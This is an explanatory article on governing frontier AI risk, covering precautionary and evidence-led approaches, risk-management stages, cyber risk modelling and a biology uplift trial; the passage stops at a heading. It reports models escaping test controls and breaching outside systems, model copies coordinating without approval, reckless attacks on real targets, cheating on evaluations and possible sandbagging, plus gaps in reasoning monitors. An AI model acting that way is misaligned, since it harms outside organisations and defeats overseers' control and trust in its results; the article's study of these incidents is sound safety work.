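# Risk management for advanced AI and the debate between precautionary and evidence-led governance

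## The risks of frontier AI and the two approaches to governing them

Companies and governments manage the risks of advanced AI by identifying how a system could cause serious harm, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level they accept. Engineers and regulators did this for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI. Their methods apply only partly to AI, because models change within months and there are no decades of accident records. As a result, people who agree on most of the facts about these models still disagree about how much evidence of danger a restriction should require.

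The argument is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments, defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers train such a model to pick up patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data. Because they don't write its abilities in as rules, they have to test it to learn what it can do. By late 2026 the leading models work as agents that write and run software, use tools, and carry on with a job for many hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a job by how long it takes a skilled person. By that measure, the jobs that leading models could complete had been doubling in length every four months, and some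 abilities are still growing at about that pace, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that bear on AI research are getting harder to measure. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026).

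### Three kinds of severe risk

AI can do harm in many ways, from fraud to lost jobs. Three kinds of severe harm come up repeatedly in the debate about restricting frontier models.

One risk is that someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon but lacks the training could succeed with expertise from a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models can already provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but they find it hard to say how much material barriers still hold such a person back.

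Another risk is misuse for cyberattack. An attacker could use a model to find a flaw in software that many organisations run and write code to exploit it, then break in before anyone has fixed the flaw. There is more evidence for this risk. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders use it too, and it is uncertain which side will gain more.

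Another risk is loss of human control, in which a model working on its own takes harmful steps that nobody directed, gets around the restrictions meant to stop it, and leaves people with no clear way to regain control. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. The events of summer 2026 show that this judgment quickly became outdated.

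The evidence for these three scenarios is uneven. Researchers can point to real cyberattacks, but for harms that depend on abilities models do not yet have, they rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Some of the worst outcomes therefore have the least direct evidence, and much of the debate is about how to respond to that.

### Hazard, risk, deep uncertainty and irreversibility

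A hazard is a source of possible harm, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A model's ability to find software flaws is a hazard even if nobody misuses it, but the size of the risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how fast people repair their software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that standards define risk differently. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm, while the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The paper gives priority to the safety guide for frontier AI because the main aim in that field is to protect people.

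In the simplest case, a gambler loses $60 if a die lands on six and nothing otherwise. The gambler cannot predict the next throw but knows every possible result and the odds of each, and so can calculate the average loss per throw as 1/6 × $60 = $10. Anyone else who looks at the die would calculate the same average.

The risk from a new drug is harder to estimate. The drug might cause liver failure, and at first nobody knows how often. But researchers can give it to a large number of similar people and count the cases. If 3,000 patients take it and none suffers liver failure, the researchers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5% (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). Doctors may still disagree about whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough, but they have an agreed way of estimating the rate.

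There may be no such number for a wholly new technology. Nobody has a long run of earlier cases to count, informed people can give estimates that differ a hundredfold with no trial to settle who is right, and nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot give agreed probabilities or do not know some of the outcomes at all. A person can still write down a probability, but other people have no shared reason to accept it.

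Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. Researchers can run an experiment to test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help, much like the drug trial. The question of whether a future model will permanently escape human control is much more like the last case. A lot of confusion comes from treating all AI risk as one kind or the other.

A harm or decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards, however likely or unlikely it was. A gambler who loses $60 on the roll of a die can earn it back, but one who loses his life on the same roll cannot recover it, even though the odds are the same. A regulator can withdraw a drug from sale but cannot bring back the patients it killed. The standard example of an irreversible decision in AI is releasing an open-weight model, which means publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) for anyone to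 download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can withdraw the model quickly and learn from a mistake, provided people can recover from the mistake.

### The test-environment incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had got past the controls of a test environment with no direct internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test of how well they could attack computers. OpenAI had weakened their usual tendency to refuse so that it could measure this ability.

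OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account and traced most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release. Copies of the model working on separate tasks had exchanged messages and divided up work without approval. One team at OpenAI had seen early signs in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in July did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning but had not been running it on these tests. The company estimated that the version in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible.

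The first disclosure led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations without authorisation. Unlike in the first disclosure, the cause was a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside firm, which left the internet accessible even though the models had been told they had no access to it. The Claude models therefore did not break out of a testing environment, although Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) later described both companies' models as having "broken out of testing environments".

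At first Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on faulty operations. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of the exercise, and the company largely accepted this. In a longer assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models' conduct was itself at fault. They had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow task. When researchers replayed part of one run with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the test it had been set. The assessment was still a large revision of the July explanation, drawn from the same logs, and the first announcement had given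 readers little basis for settling on either view.

Both companies then paused some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical.

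Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It also suspended the higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August it had resumed the cyber evaluations and most of the training, though some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for review. Nolan (2026) in *Fortune* described this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, which makes it sound broader than it was.

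Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves, though METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, independently investigated how OpenAI's models behaved and published their own report. METR has an agreement to do the same at Anthropic. The incidents established that under test conditions, without the safeguards that normally surround released products, these models can enter real systems that nobody told them to enter. That is a hazard, but the incidents did not produce agreement on the probability of catastrophe, and people who already disagreed about it could each fit the summer's events into their existing views.

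### The precautionary and the evidence-led approach

Advocates of the precautionary approach argue that when a technology could do irreparable damage, waiting for proof may mean waiting until the damage is done. They think its developers should have to show that it is acceptably safe, and that restraint is sensible until they do, because a delay, unlike a catastrophe, can be made up for. The precautionary principle itself is a family of rules, some much more demanding than this. In a precautionary spirit, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries in September 2026 to put "cast-iron guarantees" around AI before it was too late.

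Advocates of evidence-led governance reply that restrictions also do harm, and that the people harmed are easy to overlook, such as a patient whose treatment arrives years late or a security team without the tool that would have found a flaw first. Because almost anyone can tell a frightening story about a new technology, they argue that governments should base restrictions on evidence of risk, keep them in proportion to that evidence, and fund better evidence where it is thin. They disagree among themselves about what counts as evidence and how much is enough.

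Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The precautionary and evidence-led camps both accept that either error is possible, but they disagree about which to risk when the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose a company has a new model that might help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The model answers expert questions about laboratory work well. The company then runs a small trial in which some volunteers attempt related but harmless tasks with the model and others attempt them without it. The assisted group does slightly better, but the difference could easily be luck, so the company still doesn't know whether the model helps.

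A precautionary adviser would tell the company to withhold the model, or at least to remove or block its help with biology, until a better trial shows that the danger is small. An evidence-led adviser would more likely allow the release with monitoring and limited safeguards, fund the larger trial immediately, and say beforehand what result would justify tighter limits. That adviser would also point out that blocking biology questions takes a useful tool away from many legitimate researchers because of a result that may be noise.

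A simple calculation shows why both advisers' positions are reasonable. Suppose that withholding the model deprives society of benefits worth C, and that releasing it leads with probability p to a catastrophe whose harm is L. On average, release is the better choice only if p is smaller than C/L. If the harm is a hundred times as large as the lost benefits, p has to be below 1 in 100, which may look easy to satisfy. If it is a million times as large, p has to be below one in a million, and no trial with a few hundred volunteers can show that a probability is that low. The precautionary adviser concludes that the company has not justified releasing the model. The evidence-led adviser objects that the same calculation would forbid almost anything once somebody imagined a large enough L, and wants some positive reason to believe the risk is real before giving it much weight.

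Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025. They could not rule out through testing that new models would give novices meaningful help with weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. They could do this largely because they could keep monitoring how people used the models and tighten the limits later. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a larger trial run after publication would come too late to change the decision, so an evidence-led adviser who values learning from results has much more reason to ask for the trial first.

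## The stages of risk management, from hazard to decision

The two advisers in the pathogen example were arguing over one decision, but a company that develops frontier models faces many and needs a regular process for deciding what to do about each possible danger. Older industries have such a process, and international standards describe it in general terms. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of its stages from ISO 31000 and the emphasis on preventing harm to people from ISO/IEC Guide 51, then explain what each stage involves for frontier AI. The stages are, in order, planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and the company reviews its work throughout.

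### From planning to review

Suppose a company is about to train a model that will be unusually good at writing and testing software. In the planning stage, it decides what to assess and how to judge the results. It starts from what it knows about the model, its likely users and how others could foreseeably misuse it. It ends with a written scope and criteria, including how much risk it will accept. If it set the criteria after seeing the results, it could pick ones that the model met. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, since some safeguards take a long time to build and a release date puts pressure on everyone to compromise.

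Identification starts from that scope and produces a list of things that could go wrong, which companies usually keep in a document called a risk register. Each entry connects a hazard to an event and its consequences. For example, the model can find software flaws, a criminal group uses it to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital has to cancel operations. Chemical engineers look for hazards systematically by going through a plant's design and asking what would happen if each pipe carried no fluid, too much, or too little. This works less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything it might do. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to add open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list of categories.

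In the analysis stage, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm for each entry in the register. It draws on tests of the model, outside evaluators, records of past incidents and expert judgment. Test scores measure only the hazard, so analysts have to combine them with facts about attackers and their targets to estimate the risk.

In the evaluation stage, the company compares that estimate with the criteria it set during planning. If the risk is acceptable, the company can go ahead, and it should record why. Engineers in some industries write this up as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well safety cases suit frontier AI, because an argument about known dangers can't rule out dangers nobody has identified.

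If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to reduce it. Guide 51 ranks the ways to do this. The best is to design the hazard out of the product, the next best is to put a guard around it, and the weakest is to tell users how to stay safe. This is because a safe design keeps working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed and users may not follow instructions. For an AI model, the nearest thing to safe design is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning a complex scientific subject, though it does much less to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Most other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse or filtering what users type, are guards. In one public competition, people carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models from seven companies.

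After the company acts to reduce a risk it has judged unacceptable, it has to estimate the residual risk, meaning whatever remains after mitigation, and compare it with the same criteria as before, because a safeguard may turn out weaker than its designers hoped or create a new problem. If the residual risk is still too high, the company adds further safeguards and assesses the model again. If it runs out of safeguards before the risk is acceptable, it has to hold the model back, or withdraw it if people are already using it.

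Review continues after release because attackers learn and people build new tools around a model that make it more capable. The company compares its predictions with what happens and returns to the earlier stages when they differ. Somebody also has to act on the findings, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident showed. Campos and colleagues would give each risk a named owner among the senior managers, have other people challenge that owner's decisions, and have independent auditors check that the whole process works.

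### Risk tolerance, ALARP and capability thresholds

The most important criterion from the planning stage is the risk tolerance, the most risk a decision-maker has said it will accept. In American aviation, the regulator sets it. Failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through a democratic process, because it represents the risk society will accept from these systems.

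A risk below the limit may still be worth reducing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may consider cost when deciding what is practicable. An operator whose risk is 1 in 50,000 should fit a cheap valve that would halve it, but doesn't have to rebuild the plant for a tiny improvement.

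AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without help. A limit on risk is a cap on the likelihood of harm to people, such as a chance of less than 1% a year of a certain amount of damage. Capability thresholds are much easier to apply because a company can measure a model's abilities before anyone outside has used it.

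The risk from a model can change while its capability score stays the same, for instance if software firms start fixing flaws faster or criminals find ways around the model's refusals. A company also can't use a capability threshold to work out how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Campos and colleagues try to connect measurements of a model to a limit on risk. A company can't directly measure a 1% annual chance of disaster, so it picks things that it can measure. A key risk indicator is a measured sign of danger, either from the model, such as its score on hacking tasks, or from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI. A key control indicator is a measure of how well safeguards work, such as how often people succeed in tricking the model into helping them.

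The company then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the danger reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the company must protect it to a specified security standard to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That 1% chance is the company's tolerance, and it chooses the Cybench score and the security standard to stay within it.

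Some control indicators measure how hard it would be to steal the model, and others how hard it would be to misuse it. Once a model is capable of causing serious harm by itself, the company would also need positive evidence that it won't. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance of this for large language models.

The risk tolerance, the level of danger and the strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so any two determine the third. A company with a strict tolerance and weak safeguards can only develop weak models. If it can't reach the level of safeguards its model requires, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can. They also suggest treating the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants a much better coding model can allocate more of its budget to cyber risk, but this leaves less for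 other risks.

### An invented cyber example

The numbers in this example are invented. Criminal groups attack small firms in some region 100 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is

100 × 5% × $1 million = $5 million a year.

A new model, if it had no safeguards, would help the criminals to launch more attacks and to succeed more often:

150 × 8% × $1 million = $12 million a year.

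The model would therefore add $7 million. If the tolerated increase is $2 million, the safeguards must remove at least $5 million of the $7 million, or about 71%.

Some safeguards that look good enough would fail this test. Suppose the company stopped the model from improving the criminals' success rate, but the criminals still launched 150 attacks. The loss would be $7.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than before and still over the limit. If the company instead held the number of attacks at 100 but the success rate rose to 8%, the loss would be $8 million, also over the limit. When both rise, their effects multiply, so an analyst who studied them separately and added the results would find an increase of $5.5 million instead of the full $7 million.

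If a model without safeguards would add harm A and the tolerated increase is T, the safeguards must remove at least a fraction 1 − T/A of the added harm. If A is $7 million and T is $2 million, that fraction is about 71%. For a later model that would add $40 million of harm, with the same T, it is 95%. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, even if they work just as well as before.

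The calculation also assumes that the company knows how well its safeguards work. Suppose they remove 80% of the added harm in testing, but real attackers get around a quarter of that protection. The safeguards then remove only 60%, which leaves $2.8 million, and the company has broken its limit without knowing it. To remove 71% in practice, the safeguards would need to remove about 95% in testing, with the extra protection serving as a safety margin in case the company is wrong.

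Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those who sign have to include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that people evade or switch off. They found that company policies often had no such margin.

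A company that followed ALARP might not stop at $2 million either. If a filter that costs $50,000 a year would prevent another $500,000 in losses, the company should install it.

Limiting how much each new model can add to losses doesn't limit the total. If each model may add $2 million to the annual loss, three releases can raise it from $5 million to $11 million without breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could happen in practice, because AI companies increasingly judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be the company's own previous model or one that a competitor has already released.

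### Estimating the numbers

A real company has to estimate the figures that the example took for granted, and the EU Code gives it a lot of freedom in how to present them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company can express a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form, using words, numbers or both. It could call a harm "unlikely" and its impact "high", or it could give a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

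Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made one of the first detailed attempts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Much as in the invented example, for each kind they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimated these figures for attacks without AI, mostly from data that predates its widespread use by attackers.

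They estimated the chance of success by breaking each attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking the data. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimated each step's chance of working if the one before had worked, then multiplied these chances together. A little help at every step can therefore make a large difference. If an attack has five steps that each work 55% of the time, it succeeds about 5% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, that rises to nearly 8%, the same change as in the invented example.

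Murray and colleagues next estimated how these figures change as AI improves. They measured AI ability with Cybench and with BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. No data links a score on either to a criminal's chances of success, so they asked experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to work on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. The experts imagined that the attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. They then gave a best guess for each quantity, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. After discussing one another's answers, they answered again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

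Each expert had to supply about 50 estimates for this one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could do every benchmark task would raise them further. The most important factor differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder those attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The narrowing is an artifact of the method, so the result is weak evidence that AI makes espionage harder.

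Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with people only on the ransomware scenario for small businesses. The two groups gave similar probabilities for each step, within 6% of each other on average. But the people expected AI to have a much larger effect on quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. On the other hand, the models leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers can use the AI fully, with no working safeguards, which would make the results too high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

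Jackson and colleagues compare this attack-by-attack method with another, in which analysts draw a network of causes, including the defenders' measures, and calculate the chance that the harm exceeds a set limit. The network is well suited to deciding whether a model is over the limit, while a detailed attack model makes it easier to see which safeguard would help most. A standard network of this kind can't represent a loop, so it is hard to use when attackers and defenders respond to each other.

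### The objection that numbers give false precision

Many people distrust this kind of modelling because a number can look more certain than it is. A manager who reads "$12 million" may forget that it came from a few people's guesses about something nobody has observed. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, especially when an organisation uses them to compare very different risks.

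Adding detail can make this worse. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might rise and fall together, and Jackson and colleagues report that most modellers assume none do. That assumption is unlikely to hold, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The result is also very hard to check. An insurer can compare a model of flooding with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent one.

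Murray and colleagues reply that experts can find exactly where they disagree when risk estimates are published as numbers, but not when they are given in words. Two people can both call a risk "moderate" when one expects ten successful attacks a year and the other expects a thousand. Jackson and colleagues would give up some precision. They favour several simple models over one elaborate model, and report that experts at their workshop saw value in combining many weak pieces of evidence to get an estimate that is right at least to the nearest factor of ten. If models with different assumptions all rank the same safeguard first, a company can act on that ranking even though the models give different dollar estimates.

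This is a good reply for some decisions. In the invented example, suppose the company knew only that the criminals' success rate with AI would be between 6% and 12%, so the added loss would be between $4 million and $13 million. Both figures are well above the tolerated $2 million, so the company would know that the model needs safeguards. But it wouldn't know whether they have to remove $2 million of harm or $11 million. If it reported only the middle of the range, it would hide how wide the range is, which matters most for deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

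A wider range doesn't help with scenarios that nobody has modelled. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards or show that a model is too dangerous, but it can't show that a model is safe enough, which is usually what a company wants to know before a release.

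### What companies have written down, and what is missing

Companies have adopted little of this in their published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies, the documents in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. In the 2026 revision, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would score 54% overall.

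No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model.

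A company that combined all the companies' best governance practices, such as board oversight and audits, would score 75%. The median score was 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying what others already do. On analysis and evaluation, combining the best practices would yield only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed may not exist yet.

A low score doesn't prove that a company manages its risks badly. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they would miss good work a company keeps private and give credit for promises it breaks. They checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

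The assessors also worked at SaferAI, which produced the framework by Campos and colleagues, and they took their criteria from that framework. A company with a different but effective approach would do poorly on those criteria. SaferAI's researchers also led the work on the nine cyber models and helped to write the paper by Jackson and colleagues, so much of this case for putting numbers on AI risk comes from one group.

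The industry still has no agreed risk tolerance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes substantial differences between companies' thresholds, including in which risks they cover. It proposes translating them into common numerical minimums that an auditor could check, for cyberattacks, biological risk and the automation of AI research. Until companies or regulators agree on something like this, two companies could assess the same model competently and reach opposite decisions.

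Nobody has a good way to add up different kinds of risk. A company might estimate that a model adds $2 million a year in cyber losses and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a biological attack, but have no figure for the damage to privacy. Other industries sometimes take a weighted sum, or accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much, but both methods need a common scale. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies tend to judge each risk separately. A model could therefore pass every test even though its total risk was too high. It also isn't clear whether failing a single test should rule out the whole model.

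There are also few rules for models that a company uses only internally. Developers often use their most advanced models internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about how they decide on releases. Some researchers suspect that many companies have no proper process for deciding on internal use. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does require large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, and a company can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A check done only before release would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

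## What tests of AI models can and cannot show

A company that follows this process still needs evidence about its model, most of which comes from capability evaluations, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and incident data. People often cite one kind of evidence to support a claim that requires another.

### Four kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best out of it. They might turn off its refusals, give it a practice network to break into, and check whether it retrieves a hidden file. If it succeeds without cheating, it has the ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read the record of a run before they count it as a success. A failure doesn't rule out the ability, because the model might succeed at different tasks or with a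 different set-up.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers put the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish a job, and count how often it breaks the rule. The result is evidence of how often the model misbehaves in similar situations. A low rate may mean that the model tends to follow the rule, or only that it couldn't find a way to break it.

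An uplift study compares how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without AI help. It provides the most direct evidence about misuse, because a model can answer every exam question on laboratory work and still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Its results show the effect of the models tested on the people and tasks studied.

Incident data are records of what models have done outside a controlled test, or when a test's controls failed. One incident proves that something can happen, but calculating a rate requires finding all the incidents and knowing how many opportunities there were. The search that found Anthropic's first three incidents missed a group of runs in which models also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of roughly 481 million records, which found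 four incidents in all. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of those records for closer review, so 481 million overstates the number of opportunities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

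### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The invented company in the pathogen example ran a small uplift study and got an unclear answer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) also got an unclear answer from the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience a series of 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

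All participants had the same five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

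Hong and colleagues decided beforehand to judge the trial by how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, and also with AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

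Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

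"No significant difference" means that chance could easily have produced the gap between the groups. Whether a trial can detect a real effect depends on its size and on how many people succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

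The trial is still evidence against some of the more worrying predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it, but both groups did worse than that. The combined estimate also makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chances of success on a typical task by more than 2.6.

These results may not hold for later models, or for people who are better at using them. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though a photograph of a failing experiment could be very informative. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a novice working alone would face obstacles that these participants did not.

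### Why failing to find danger is weak evidence

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does the thing they fear. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, they look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

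(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model completes n test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, that limit is about 1%. After 3,000, it is about 1 in 1,000, as in the drug trial described earlier. Testers need about 3 million clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

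A 1% upper bound on the failure rate may be fine for an occasional nuisance. But if people give a model ten million tasks a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100,000 failures a day. A company could perhaps run 3 million automated tests if each one were cheap, but that many trials are impossible when each requires a novice to do eight weeks of laboratory work.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each run adds new information. Three million small variations on ten scenarios are much closer to ten independent trials than to 3 million. And people who want to misuse a model deliberately look for the rare request that works, which a random sample of requests could easily miss.

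Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computation during a test changed both its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. In work with the security company Irregular, agents succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they were allowed more computation. A well-funded attacker might therefore get more out of a model than its testers did.

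A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it checked for this by having another AI review GPT-5's written reasoning and by asking OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review also caught many cases of cheating. These checks work only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour and the developer answers honestly.

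### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

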